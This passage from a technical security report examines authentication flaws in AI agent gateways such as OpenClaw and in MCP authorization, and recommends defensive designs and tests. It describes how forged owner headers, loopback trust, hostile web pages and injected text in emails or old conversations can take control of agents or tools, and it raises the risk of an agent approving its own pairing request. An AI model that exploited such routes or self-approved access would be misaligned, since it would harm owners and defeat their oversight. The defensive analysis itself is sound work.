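| Flowise's internal header (CVE-2026-30820) | A header marking the request as internal | Any logged-in user | An ordinary account | New API keys, stored credentials | The header no longer bypasses authorization (3.0.13) |
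| OpenClaw's declared scopes (CVE-2026-22172) | The client's list of its own permissions | Any client with the shared secret | The gateway's token or password | Administrative commands | The gateway clears scopes that nothing on the server supports (2026.3.12) |
| OpenClaw behind a reverse proxy | A loopback source address | Nobody had to, because the address was the proxy's own | A gateway reachable through a local proxy | Control of the gateway | Requests forwarded by an unlisted proxy no longer count as local (January 26, 2026) |
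| BlueBubbles plugin (CVE-2026-29613) | A loopback source address | Nobody had to | The webhook's public address | Fake messages to the agent | Loopback requests need the password too (2026.2.13) |
| ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025) | The declared client type and a loopback address | Any web page, for the client type | A visit from the owner and a guessable password | Control of the gateway | Origin checks and limits on guessing for browsers (2026.2.25) |
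| AutoJack | Nothing | Nobody had to | A browser or agent that opened the page | Any program, run under the developer's account | The login check covers the MCP addresses (commit b047730) |
| Proxy identity headers (CVE-2026-53832) | A user name in a header from loopback | Any local program | Access to the gateway's port and a permitted name | That user's identity | The gateway refuses such headers from loopback by default (2026.5.18) |
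| Nextcloud Talk names | A display name | Any user of the chat server | An account there | The right to instruct the agent | Only the fixed account ID counts (repaired by April 2026) |

The row on the reverse proxy describes the fault that left some control panels open to outsiders in January. According to Fogel and Cohen, Jamieson O'Reilly reported it to OpenClaw's developers, who fixed it on January 26. Before then, the gateway checked only the connection's address. The fix made it also check for forwarding headers, and stop treating a request as local if it had them and came from a proxy the operator hadn't listed.

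### Who could reach the server

Only two of the nine cases, the owner header and the proxy identity headers, required control of a program on the gateway's own machine. An outsider could exploit most of the others through a website, a chat service or a public address.

In four cases an outsider could get in even if the server was listening only on loopback. A proxy made the final connection in the January flaw and in BlueBubbles, and a browser made it in ClawJacked and AutoJack.

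An operator's priorities therefore depend on the installation. For one person with a laptop and no proxy, the flaws exploited through a web page mattered most, and a forged owner header much less. On a server that several people share, the order was nearly reversed, because a colleague with an ordinary account could exploit the Flowise flaw or send a false identity header without luring anyone to a website.

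Some flaws fall between local and remote. GCVE's *CVE-2026-32045* (2026) describes one in OpenClaw, which accepted Tailscale identity headers on ordinary HTTP routes that should have required a token or password. A caller on a trusted private network could therefore get in without either. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.21.

### Missing checks and checks on the wrong fact

AutoJack worked because the server didn't check who was connecting to its MCP address. OpenClaw had a similar fault until January 26. Fogel and Cohen found that a gateway with no configured token or password gave full access to anyone who could connect. A developer can find this kind of mistake by sending a request without a credential and seeing whether it succeeds.

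That test wouldn't have found the problem with the owner header, because the server correctly refused anyone without a token. Flowise also refused anyone who hadn't logged in. The mistake appears only when a caller with legitimate but limited access makes a false claim. Developers are less likely to test for this because they have to think of their own clients as possible impostors.

Loopback trust is even harder to find by looking for false input, because nothing in the request has to be false. The developers had checked that the connection came from a loopback address, which was true but didn't establish who was calling.

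The repairs differ accordingly. AutoGen's maintainers extended a login check they already had. Suwansathit and colleagues observe that most of the chat adapter repairs they examined removed code and that none needed new cryptography, since the adapters already received a fixed account ID. For the owner header, OpenClaw's developers had to create a second token because the server had no reliable evidence of a caller's role.

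### What 470 advisories show

Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, compare their full set of OpenClaw advisories, which runs to mid-April 2026, with an earlier one from February:

| Part of OpenClaw | February | April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 |
| Message channels | 35 | 119 |
| Rules on which commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tools | 40 | 69 |
| Everything else | 29 | 84 |
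| Total | 190 | 470 |

The gateway and the message channels together account for just over half of the April total. OpenClaw decides who is giving a command in these two places, although many of their advisories concern other faults. The gateway also has the most serious ratings, with 7 critical advisories and 47 high.

Suwansathit and colleagues' main finding is that OpenClaw had no central place for decisions about trust. Developers made them separately at each call site, where one part of the code uses another. A developer working on one adapter or tool would make an assumption that seemed reasonable there, and nobody checked how it combined with assumptions made elsewhere. The researchers recommend a single policy check that receives the whole context of a request, including whether it began with the owner, an agent or another session.

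The cases support this diagnosis fairly well. OpenClaw had to fix both its owner check and its limit on declared scopes again, because the first repairs had missed other routes. But a central check also needs good evidence. If OpenClaw had sent every request through one function that read the owner header, the same false claim would have worked on every route, though one repair would later have fixed them all.

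The finding also rests on fewer than 470 advisories. The paper's detailed sections still use the February counts. The full set shows where researchers reported flaws, but the argument about causes depends on a close reading of selected code changes.

All the advisories concern OpenClaw, an unusually prominent project. OpenClaw counted 1,309 security reports from January 10 to April 30, of which it published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, it published 14 and rejected the rest. The 470 in the study are presumably published ones, since OpenClaw published 535 over a slightly longer period. Li and colleagues, by contrast, cite public trackers that listed just over 100 advisories by April.

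OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, argues in the same post that fame attracts reports because researchers like to have their names on a flaw in a well-known project. His example of a typical invalid report is that someone who already has the token can do harm with it. He has an obvious interest in this argument, and OpenClaw decides what is invalid under its own trust model, which some researchers dispute. But his point about attention is sound, because a framework with five advisories may be safer than OpenClaw or may not have been examined.

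### The Trail of Bits audit

An audit avoids some of these problems because a chosen team examines the code systematically. The security company Trail of Bits completed an audit of OpenClaw in September 2026 under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme for security work on open-source software.

 

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which AI models search code for flaws and engineers separate the real ones from plausible false ones. In its first week, the programme led to 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the engineers review each finding before a project's maintainers see it, which should spare the maintainers most of the invalid reports that OpenClaw complains about.

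The auditors confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of OpenClaw's own report. They rated 2 as high severity, 16 as medium, 6 as low and none as critical. OpenClaw fixed every flaw that needed repair in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 LTS (long-term support).

Several causes came up repeatedly:

- Permissions didn't carry over correctly when an agent's request went through several steps.
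- OpenClaw had more than one internal name for the same thing, and its checks treated the names inconsistently.
- A check examined one resource or action, and the program then used another.
- A long-running task could keep access that the owner had since withdrawn.

The first cause resembles the hook flaw, in which an automated run received the owner's token. The third is the general form of BadHost, in which the middleware checked one page and the router served another. So the auditors found familiar kinds of mistakes in code that researchers had been examining for months.

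The 24 flaws can't be compared directly with the 470 advisories, because the audit covered later code and counted only flaws that engineers had confirmed. The audit also wasn't entirely independent, since OpenAI supports OpenClaw and employs Steinberger, and the published account comes from the project. But Trail of Bits is an outside company, and the account reports two serious flaws, which a project wouldn't invent to make itself look good.

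### Evidence of real attacks

Most published research on these flaws consists of demonstrations. Oasis Security took over a test agent, and Microsoft ran a calculator program. These demonstrations prove that an attack works under test conditions, but they aren't real-world incidents.

SecurityBrief Asia reports that the search service Censys saw public OpenClaw installations rise from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. Like the figures from Shodan and ZoomEye, this count doesn't show how many installations were vulnerable or how many incidents occurred.

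Impostors have already misrepresented themselves to what they took to be a real gateway. In January, Fogel and Cohen set up a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port and received the first probes within minutes. Some callers asked for old versions of the protocol, apparently to avoid newer security checks. Others claimed administrative scopes, and one posed as the Control UI.

Fogel and Cohen conclude that the attackers had read OpenClaw's source code, and many requests did name commands that exist. But some tried to run programs through a command the gateway doesn't have, which the researchers think came from an attack on another product. Two-thirds of the traffic came from a single address, and the article doesn't give the total number of requests. Fogel and Cohen also suggest that attackers were finding unpatched gateways, but attempts on a decoy can't show that.

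A later decoy attracted less interest. James Brine's *OpenClaw Dashboard (Global)* (2026) recorded six events on June 15, all of them generic probes. On June 4 Brine had recorded 25 events, made up of 24 generic probes and one scan for administrative pages. Two days of data from a different kind of decoy are too little to establish a trend.

Flare's *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups* makes a much stronger claim, but it combines attempts on gateways with malicious skills. Li and colleagues report that investigators eventually identified 1,184 malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace. Suwansathit and colleagues describe one disguised as a finance tool, with instructions telling users to install a harmful program. The skill's author didn't need to impersonate the owner, because the owner installed it.

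MITRE (2026) identified seven attack techniques unique to OpenClaw. It described all the techniques it studied as either demonstrated or seen elsewhere in real use, so the summary doesn't establish that anyone had used them against OpenClaw's users.

There is little evidence about whether individual flaws have been exploited. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* reported no confirmed widespread exploitation of CVE-2026-25253, which allows token theft through a link. The vulnerability database OpenCVE lists exploitation of the owner-header flaw as "none", and GCVE has the same entry for the Tailscale flaw. The OpenCVE assessment dates from May 7, a week before Cyera publicly described the owner-header attack, so it can't rule out later exploitation.

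BadHost is the only one of these flaws with confirmed attacks. CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in September, which confirms attacks on software built with Starlette, but not necessarily on AI agents. The lack of confirmed incidents for the other flaws is only mildly reassuring, because the logs attribute all of the agent's work to the owner, who would have to notice that they never requested some of it.

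## How to authenticate clients on the same machine

To record who asked for a task, a gateway has to know which client sent each request. On a single machine this needs little new technology. The gateway gives each client a random secret, keeps a record of what the owner allows that client to do, and checks both before every operation:

```
if Host is not one of the gateway's own names:     refuse
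if Origin is present and not on the list:          refuse

client = the record that belongs to this credential
if there is no such record:                        refuse, count and log

scopes = the scopes in the client's record
if the client asked for fewer:                     scopes = scopes ∩ requested

needed = the scope registered for this operation
if needed is missing or not in scopes:             refuse and log

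carry out the operation and log the client's name
```

The caller's address plays no part in this, and nothing the caller writes can add to its rights.

### A credential for every connection

A client that connects over loopback has to present a credential like any other client. This rule alone would have stopped the AutoJack page, and it rules out the exceptions for local callers in BlueBubbles and Canvas. OpenClaw now follows it on its main port. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, a gateway with no valid authentication method refuses WebSocket connections, and the setup program generates a token even if the gateway listens only on loopback. The program can save the token where the owner's tools will look for it, so the owner hardly notices the requirement.

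The gateway also uses the token to look up the client's role and scopes in its own records, and it ignores any role stated in the request. OpenClaw's two-token fix for the owner header is the simplest version of this design.

The record of the owner's approval has to be for the same credential that the client proved it holds. OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* describes an OpenClaw flaw in which a client with the gateway's shared secret could add a new device identity, signed with its own key, and receive operator.admin without the owner's approval of the device. The signature proved only that the client held the device's key. The flaw affected versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24, and OpenClaw planned to fix it in 2026.2.25.

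According to OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, a client's declared name and type no longer affect whether it may change a session. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* describes one exception elsewhere, in which an internal helper program keeps the scopes it declares if it uses a reserved client name, connects directly over loopback, and has the shared secret. Anyone with that secret can already act as the owner on other routes, so an impostor gains little, but giving the helper its own credential would make the exception unnecessary.

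### One revocable credential per client

If every client uses the same secret, the gateway can't distinguish them, and the owner can't revoke one client's access without replacing the secret in all the others. On several HTTP routes, OpenClaw's shared token also gives the caller the full set of operator scopes, even if the caller asked for fewer. Owners should treat this token like an administrator's password and let each client use the device token it receives after pairing.

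The owner can replace or revoke each device token separately. OpenClaw sends a replacement token only to the device whose token is being replaced. A gateway can also store a hash of each token instead of the token itself. The hash is enough to recognize the token but not to reconstruct it, so someone who copies the gateway's records can't log in with them.

Revoking a client's credential has to close its open connections too. A WebSocket can stay open for days, and a gateway that checks the credential only when the connection opens would keep accepting commands from a client the owner had removed.

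### Limits on guessing, without a local exemption

ClawJacked depended on unlimited guesses from loopback. OpenClaw has since limited guesses from browsers, but its general exemption for other loopback clients remains available. The concern behind such exemptions is reasonable because all local clients share the address 127.0.0.1. If the gateway locks out an address after ten failures, one misconfigured script can lock out the owner.

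A gateway can avoid this by delaying its answer to each wrong guess instead of locking anyone out, and by letting connected clients continue. OpenClaw counts failed guesses from browsers separately for each website, which protects the owner's dashboard from a hostile page. An overall limit for browsers is also useful because one attacker can own many websites.

The limit mainly helps owners who use passwords, but the log is useful to every owner, because thousands of failed logins from the owner's machine mean that something there is broken or hostile. A gateway that doesn't count local failures wouldn't detect this.

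### Pairing that the new client can't approve

OpenClaw's *Gateway-owned pairing* describes the normal procedure for a new node:

1. The node asks to join, and the gateway stores the request for five minutes.
2. The owner approves it from the command line or a control interface.
3. The gateway generates a new token, and the node reconnects with it.

Approval protects the owner only if the new client can't approve itself. A terminal command works well for approving a browser, because a web page can't type in a terminal, but an agent that can run commands under the owner's account could approve its own request. The owner should confirm an agent's request on a phone or another device the agent doesn't control.

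The owner also needs to know which request they are approving. Each device supplies its own name, so an impostor can call itself "Alice's laptop" and request pairing while Alice is pairing her laptop. If the gateway and the new device each display a short code for the request, Alice can check that the codes match before she approves it.

In OpenClaw, an approver who is not an administrator can approve a new device only if they already hold every scope it requests. If a paired device later requests broader scopes, the gateway creates a new request for the owner.

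OpenClaw's macOS app can skip the approval prompt if it logs in to the gateway's machine over SSH as the same user. This is better than automatically approving loopback connections because it is just as convenient and proves access to an account, which a loopback address doesn't.

### Browser checks and new routes

In the outline above, the server checks the Origin and Host headers first, so a hostile page can't guess at a password, even if it uses DNS rebinding. A request that passes both checks still needs the credential.

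An Origin check also can't distinguish between two pages with the same origin. OpenClaw serves its Control UI from the same port as its Canvas pages, which an agent may have written. If a hostile email led the agent to write a malicious page, that page would pass the Origin check and, unless the browser isolated it, could read a token that the Control UI had stored. OpenClaw therefore warns operators not to let Canvas share an origin with a privileged interface.

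AutoGen Studio's developers exempted a group of addresses from authentication and then forgot to protect one of them. It is safer to require developers to name a scope for each new operation and have the gateway refuse any operation without one. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* describes a gateway that follows this rule and also works out the required scope from the contents of each request, since the same operation can be harmless or dangerous. For example, sending an ordinary command to a connected computer needs operator.write, but sending one that controls that computer's browser needs operator.admin.

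An authentication rule in the main server doesn't protect a second server that the same program opens. GitLab lists a flaw in which OpenClaw started an unauthenticated local server for controlling its sandboxed browser, because the sandbox setup code failed to pass on the authentication settings. If the server had refused to start without a credential, this mistake would have produced an error message.

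### A port and a token file

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* offers developers of local servers a choice of HTTP with a token, a restricted channel such as a Unix socket, or stdio, which gives access only to the client. Stdio suits a tool with one client, but a gateway has several clients and keeps running after they disconnect, so it needs one of the other two options.

A TCP port with a token works on every operating system, and a browser can use it. When the gateway first starts, it generates at least 128 random bits and writes them to a file that only the owner's account can read. On Linux and macOS, permission 600 on the file and 700 on its directory exclude every other ordinary account. The gateway has to set these permissions as it creates the file, because otherwise another user could open it before they are tightened. OpenClaw's audit tool can restore the right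 permissions on OpenClaw's files, and makes equivalent changes on Windows.

Developers should also keep the token off the command line, where other users can often see it in the list of running programs.

A client connecting to a port can't tell which program is listening on it. An OpenClaw client that fails to log in with one token may try again with its stored device token, but only if it trusts the server. It trusts a server if the connection is encrypted and the client has the certificate's fingerprint on record, or if the server is on loopback. A loopback address doesn't identify the server as a fingerprint does, so the client is making the same mistake as gateways that trusted callers because they connected over loopback.

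### Unix sockets and named pipes

A Unix socket has a name in the file system instead of a port number, so file permissions can control who connects to it. A web page can't open one. On Linux, a program needs write permission on the socket to connect, but some older systems ignore that permission, according to Linux man-pages' *unix* (2026). The gateway should therefore create the socket inside a directory that only the owner can enter. Linux also has abstract sockets, which have no file and ignore permissions, so they are a bad choice for a control plane.

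The operating system can also identify the caller to the gateway. On Linux, it reports the caller's process ID, user and group as they were when the connection opened. The function described in Arch Linux's *getpeereid(3bsd)* returns only the user and group, but the client can call it too. A client can therefore check which account the gateway runs under before sending its token, which it can't do on an ordinary port.

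In Debian's copy of the VPN program OpenVPN 3, the file *peercred.hpp* has a function that checks whether the caller is root, the system's administrator, or has the same account as the server. This check is sensible for programs on the host, but a process that runs as root in an ordinary Docker container also appears as root on the host, unless the operator has set Docker to map the container's account numbers to different ones on the host. A gateway that accepted root and shared its socket with such a container would treat the sandboxed agent as the administrator.

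Windows offers named pipes for the same purpose. According to Microsoft's *Named Pipe Security and Access Rights*, a new pipe by default gives full control to its creator, administrators and the system account, and lets everyone else, including anonymous callers, read from it. The gateway should instead set its own access list, allowing only the accounts it needs. The list should also refuse callers from other machines, as the component described in Microsoft's *All About Named Pipe Binding* does.

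Another program may already have created a pipe under the gateway's name. The security company Synacktiv describes a setting that makes the gateway's attempt to create the pipe fail in that case, so the gateway can stop and warn the owner. Clients are also at risk, because Windows can let a pipe's server act with the rights of a client that connects. Portcullis Labs calls this the most common way to gain privileges through named pipes. When opening the pipe, a client can limit the server's use of the client's rights.

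Permissive defaults are hard to withdraw once other software depends on them. MySQL's *WL#12671* describes how its developers first gave everyone full access to the database's named pipe to avoid breaking existing programs, then warned users about the setting, and only after that changed the default to no one.

### An account is not a program or an instruction

With a Unix socket or a named pipe, the server can get the caller's account from the operating system. This is much better evidence than a header or a loopback address, because an ordinary program can't choose what the system reports. But many programs run under the same account, and the system doesn't reliably show which of them is calling.

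Forshaw (2019), of Google's Project Zero security team, concluded that a Windows server shouldn't base security decisions on the process number of a pipe's client. That number identifies the process that opened the pipe, which may not be the one using it. Unix sockets have the same limitation, since a program can pass an open connection to another program.

Even a correctly identified program may be carrying out an outsider's instruction, as a browsing agent can.

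A gateway can therefore check the caller's account to keep out other users of the machine. To give the owner's terminal client more rights than an agent's tool running under the same account, it still needs a separate credential for each.

### Malicious code under the owner's account

A program running under the owner's account can usually read the token file and then pass every check described so far. A token may therefore offer little protection against malicious code already running under that account.

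The token stops web pages, strangers behind a proxy, other users and properly sandboxed tools, because they can't open the token file. It can't stop malware in the owner's account, but none of the main cases required a program that could read the owner's files.

More checks in the gateway wouldn't help against that malware. The owner has to keep the credential somewhere the malicious code can't reach, and each way of doing this has a price:

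| Measure | What it adds | What remains possible | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate account for the gateway and its agents | Malware in the owner's account can't read the gateway's stored keys, and a misled agent can't read the owner's files | Malware can use the token of the owner's own client | The owner has to share every folder the agent needs |
| A container for the agent's tools | The tools see only the files and network addresses the owner gives them | An escape through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which the container shares with the host | More setup, and some programs are missing |
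| A virtual machine | A separate kernel, so an escape is much harder | Misuse of any account connected to the agent | More memory, and slower exchange of files |
| A key held in hardware | Malware can't copy the key | Malware can ask the hardware to sign | A touch for each use, or no check on unattended requests |

Moving the gateway to its own account, as in the first row, gives two protections that owners can easily confuse. It protects the gateway from the owner's other software. It also protects the owner's files from the agent, but only if the agent's commands run under the new account too. An agent that can still run commands as the owner can read the owner's token.

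A container protects less if the owner shares the wrong things with it. OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. When it is on, tools get an empty workspace unless the owner chooses otherwise, and OpenClaw blocks sharing of folders such as the one for SSH keys, and of the socket that controls Docker. A program with access to that socket could start another container with the whole disk attached.

Some of OpenClaw's work also happens outside the sandbox. According to OpenClaw, one execution mode runs an agent's code inside the gateway's own process, and separate agent programs, such as Claude's command-line tool, run their tools directly on the host. Owners who rely on the sandbox have to turn both off.

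A hardware-held key is most useful for rare and dangerous operations. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, notes that malicious code under the same account can't extract such a key but can try to get it to sign requests. Requiring the owner to touch the key prevents silent use. This is reasonable for pairing a device or changing the approval rules, but not for a job that runs unattended every night.

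For one person with a laptop, the best tradeoff is probably to run the tools that read web pages and email in a container. This confines the part of the system that strangers can most easily influence, and the owner's programs don't have to change.

### Three clients on one gateway

Suppose an owner runs a gateway on a laptop with three clients. A terminal client administers the gateway, a browser dashboard shows what the agent is doing, and a search tool in a container looks things up in past conversations for the agent. The scope names below come from OpenClaw, but the arrangement differs from OpenClaw's, where the gateway serves all its clients through one TCP port.

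| | Terminal client | Browser dashboard | Sandboxed search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | A Unix socket in the owner's private directory | A port on 127.0.0.1 | A second Unix socket, shared with the container |
| Credential | A token in a file only the owner can read | A token tied to a key the browser generated | A token that expires with the task |
| Scopes | operator.admin | operator.read and operator.write | operator.sessions.read |
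| Permitted | Everything | Following tasks, sending messages, using tools | Reading past conversations |
| Refused | Use of its token from another account or through the port | Changing settings, approving devices | Sending messages, running commands, reading the gateway's logs |

The setup program creates the terminal client's token. To open the dashboard, the owner types a command. The terminal client then obtains a single-use code, which expires within minutes, and opens the browser with it. The browser generates a key, and the gateway links the code to that key and issues the dashboard's token. The owner confirms the pairing by typing the command, which a web page can't do. OpenClaw has a similar command, although it can give the browser administrative rights.

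When the agent starts the search tool, the gateway creates a token with a single scope and passes it into the container. The container does not hold the other two tokens or their files.

Suppose the search tool reads malicious text in an old conversation, and the text lets an attacker control the tool. The tool then sends a request to change the gateway's settings, with a header that falsely identifies it as the owner. The gateway refuses because the token's record lists only operator.sessions.read. The log shows that the request came from the search tool, so the owner knows which client to investigate.

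The tool might also find a copy of the terminal client's token, perhaps in a conversation where the owner pasted it. The gateway rejects that token on the tool's socket because its record ties the token to the terminal client's channel. Without this restriction, the most powerful token would work on every channel, and the separate sockets would add very little protection.

A hostile web page can reach only the port. The gateway rejects it because of its origin, and the page also has no token. If the dashboard requests operator.admin, the gateway leaves the dashboard's existing rights unchanged until the owner approves the request in the terminal.

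Someone who steals the dashboard's token could still tell the agent to run commands if the token has operator.write, so an owner who only wants to watch should give the dashboard operator.read alone. The search tool can also do harm within its one scope by reading a private conversation and putting the text in its answer. The agent might then repeat the text to someone else, and no check on the tool's credential would prevent that.

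### Testing with a dishonest client

To find a server that believes false claims, the developer has to write a client that holds a real credential with few rights and lies about its role:

```
for each operation that needs administrative rights:

    call it with the administrator's credential:   expect success
    restore the original settings

    call it with a read-only credential:           expect refusal

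    for each place where a caller can describe itself:
        call it with the read-only credential
        and a false claim to be the owner there:   expect refusal

and unchanged settings
```

A test can put a false claim to be the owner in headers, the message that opens a connection, the client's declared name and type, or any role or scope among the command's settings. It also needs a call that succeeds, because otherwise the gateway might be refusing the others due to a mistake in the test.

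The test should also check the gateway's settings afterwards, because a caller may reach the same effect by another route. In OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026), an OpenClaw client with only operator.write could send a chat command that changed who was allowed to message the agent. Only administrators could request that change directly, but the chat command didn't check the client's scopes again. Version 2026.3.24 fixed the flaw. A developer should therefore list the protected effects, such as adding a device or changing who can message the agent, and try to produce each one through every route available to a read-only or write-only client.

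A few more tests cover the other parts of the design:

| Test | Expected result | Flaw it would have found |
|---|---|---|
| Call every route from loopback without a credential | Refusal, except for pages meant to be public | AutoJack |
| Present the shared secret with a new device key and ask for operator.admin | A request that waits for the owner | GHSA-553v-f69r-656j |
| Connect through a real proxy on the same machine | No local privileges | The open control panels of January 2026 |
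| Send a hundred wrong passwords from loopback, as a browser and as a program | Growing delays and a log entry for each failure | ClawJacked |
| Revoke a token while its connection is open | The connection ends, and the next request fails | Tasks that kept access the owner had withdrawn, which Trail of Bits found |

The first test should take its routes from the server's own list, so that it covers a new route as soon as a developer adds one. That list won't include routes on a second server, such as OpenClaw's browser bridge. To find such servers, the developer can start the program with every feature on, use the operating system to list the ports and sockets it has opened, and try each one without a credential.

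## How to authenticate agents and tool clients across services

Private sockets and token files work only on a single machine. When an agent calls a calendar service that another company runs, the service needs another way to identify the agent and its user, and to check what that user has allowed. MCP uses an authorization server for this. The user logs in there and approves the agent's access, and the authorization server then issues a token that the agent presents to the calendar service.

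### How an MCP client gets a token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the rules in the latest revision, of July 28. They build on OAuth, the family of standards behind the web pages that ask whether one application may use a person's account at another. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the authorization server may belong to the company that offers the tools or to another organization it trusts. A client normally gets its token in these steps:

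1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and tells the client where to find the authorization server and, usually, which scopes the request needs.
2. The client contacts the authorization server and gives its client ID.
3. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server, in a request that names the MCP server it wants to use. The user logs in and approves the scopes.
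4. The authorization server returns a temporary code through the browser. The client exchanges it for an access token.
5. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server checks it each time.

Most of the rules respond to a known attack. The table combines them with those in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026):

| Rule | Attack it answers |
|---|---|
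| The server accepts only tokens issued for it | A service that receives a token uses it at another service |
| The server never passes a client's token on to another service | A thief uses the server to reach services behind it |
| An identifier for a session or stored data never counts as a login | Someone guesses or copies the identifier and takes over another user's work |
| The client proves that it started the login before it exchanges the code | A thief intercepts the temporary code |
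| The client checks which authorization server sent the code | A malicious authorization server collects a code that an honest one issued |
| Tokens never appear in web addresses | Someone finds a token in a log or a browser's history |

These rules apply only to servers that use authorization, which MCP leaves optional, so an MCP server on the internet that accepts anyone can still conform to the protocol. Ganesan cites a 2025 analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 88 percent needed credentials but only 8.5 percent used OAuth. About half relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, which often work for months and from any computer.

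### Passing a token on

Suppose the calendar server books a room through a building service in the simplest way, by forwarding the agent's own token. The building service would have to accept a token meant for the calendar server, and its log could attribute the booking to the wrong caller. If the calendar server also forwarded tokens without checking them, a thief with a stolen token could use the calendar server to reach the building service.

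MCP therefore requires the calendar server to get a separate token for the building service. This identifies the calendar server correctly, but the server could still use its access on behalf of the wrong person, as Hardy's compiler did. Model Context Protocol describes such an attack on MCP servers that use a single client ID at another company's service:

1. Alice approves the MCP server at the other service, which stores a cookie in her browser so that it won't have to ask again.
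2. An attacker registers a client with the MCP server and sends Alice a link that starts a login for that client.
3. Alice opens the link. The other service recognizes the cookie and the MCP server's client ID, and skips its approval page.
4. The MCP server sends a code to the attacker's client, which exchanges it for a token and can act as Alice.

Alice had approved the MCP server, but not the attacker's client. To prevent this attack, the MCP server must get her approval for each new client before it sends her to the other service.

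### Identifiers that aren't credentials

MCP prohibited using session IDs for authentication even before the July revision removed sessions. A server that needs to keep state, such as a shopping cart, now gives the client an identifier called a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool argument.

Having the handle doesn't prove that a caller owns the cart, because the model normally manages tool settings and the handle may end up in a conversation or a log. The Model Context Protocol recommends storing the cart under both the handle and the user's ID, and taking the user's ID from the verified token. If Bob sends Alice's handle, the server looks for it among Bob's carts and finds nothing.

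The Agentic AI Foundation points out that operators now have to set an expiry for these handles and check who owns them. Removing sessions therefore moved this risk into each server's code, where a developer can forget the check.

### Which program asked for the token

An authorization server also has to identify the client. The preferred client ID in MCP is now the web address of a document that describes the client. Only someone who controls the domain can publish that document, but anyone can copy its address and send it as their own client ID.

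A malicious program on Alice's computer can give the address of a well-known client's document and ask for the temporary code to be sent to a loopback port where it is listening. Alice sees the well-known client's name and approves the request, so the malicious program gets the code. The document shows who controls the domain but not which local program opened the port.

Authorization servers must display the host name that will receive the authorization code, and MCP recommends an extra warning if the client uses only localhost. A careful user may still approve an impostor, because genuine desktop clients also use localhost. Loopback trust is therefore a problem even in a modern OAuth login, and the agent's name in a token is only as reliable as this approval step.

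### One audience for every registry

A token's audience is the service it is meant for. The MCP Registry, a catalogue where developers publish MCP servers, checked the audience, but every installation of its software used the same audience value. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026) lists the flaw in all versions before 1.7.6.

Developers can publish from GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs for code stored on GitHub. GitHub gives the job a signed token that names the owner of the code. OSV's *GHSA-95c3-6vvw-4mrq* (2026) explains how the operator of one registry could reuse that token at another:

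1. A developer's job publishes to a test registry that an attacker controls.
2. The job asks GitHub for a token with the audience "mcp-registry" and sends it to the test registry.
3. The attacker sends the token to the main registry before it expires.
4. The main registry finds GitHub's signature and the expected audience. It gives the attacker a token for publishing under the developer's name.

A separate audience for each registry, which the advisory recommends, makes the last step fail:

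```
One audience for all registries

  token for the test registry:     audience = mcp-registry
  main registry expects:           mcp-registry              accept

A separate audience for each registry

  token for the test registry:     audience = test.example
  main registry expects:           registry.example          refuse
```

GitHub had identified the developer correctly, and nobody had forged or altered the token. But the main registry had no way to detect that the developer had meant the token for someone else. The attacker could then publish a false update to the developer's MCP server, and people who trusted the developer's name might install it.

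The flaw has a severity of only 2.1 out of 10, mainly because the developer first has to publish to a registry that the attacker controls. In May 2026 CISA recorded no exploitation. Both records misclassify the flaw as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to places it shouldn't. Developers who search by category could therefore miss it.

MCP avoids a shared audience by requiring the client to name the MCP server's web address when it requests a token. This works only if the authorization server puts that address in the token as its audience, and some don't support this. An MCP server that receives a token without an audience must verify in another way that the token is meant for it, or reject it.

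### Acting for the user or as the user

If an agent's token names only Alice, the calendar can't distinguish the agent from her. In OAuth, this is called impersonation, even though Alice has agreed to it. Using a token that names both Alice and the agent is called delegation.

With delegation, the calendar can let Alice delete meetings but stop her agent from doing so. Its log shows which of them made a change, and Alice can remove the agent's access without changing her own login. None of this works reliably with impersonation, even if the calendar checks every token correctly.

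Delegation still seems to be the less common arrangement. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that 21.9 percent of organizations give agents their own identities. Another 45.6 percent run agents on shared API keys, which may not even identify the user.

An agent may also hand part of its work to a second agent. The second agent's token should permit no more than the first's, which should permit no more than Alice approved. According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth handles a single step of delegation well, but no standard is in use for verifying a longer chain. A calendar that receives a request from the third agent may have to trust that the first two passed on Alice's limits correctly.

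### An example token

Suppose Alice lets a scheduling agent read her calendar. A token for this could contain the following fields, shown here in simplified form:

```
issuer            https://login.example
user              alice
acting agent      scheduling-agent
intended server   https://calendar.example/mcp
scopes            events:read
expiry            15 minutes after issue
key               fingerprint of the agent's public key

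signature         made by the issuer over all the fields above
```

The agent can read these fields but can't change them, because the issuer's signature would no longer match. In OpenClaw, by contrast, the caller wrote the owner header. If the agent adds a header that names Bob as the user, the calendar ignores it and takes the user from the token.

| Misuse | Field that defeats it | Why the request fails |
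|---|---|---|
| The calendar's operator sends the token to Alice's payroll service | Intended server | The token isn't for the payroll service |
| A hostile invitation persuades the agent to delete Alice's meetings | Scopes | The token permits only reading |
| A contractor finds the token in last week's log | Expiry | The token has expired |
| A thief copies the token and uses it a minute later from another computer | Key | The thief can't sign with the agent's private key |

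The scopes are an upper limit on what the agent may do. The calendar still has to check Alice's own rights, because a scope that allows reading events doesn't entitle her or her agent to read her manager's private appointments. The Model Context Protocol documentation lists relying on the token's scopes alone as a common mistake.

Real tokens may lack some of these fields, because MCP leaves the details of the authorization server to whoever runs it. The key is probably the field most often missing.

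### Tying a token to a key

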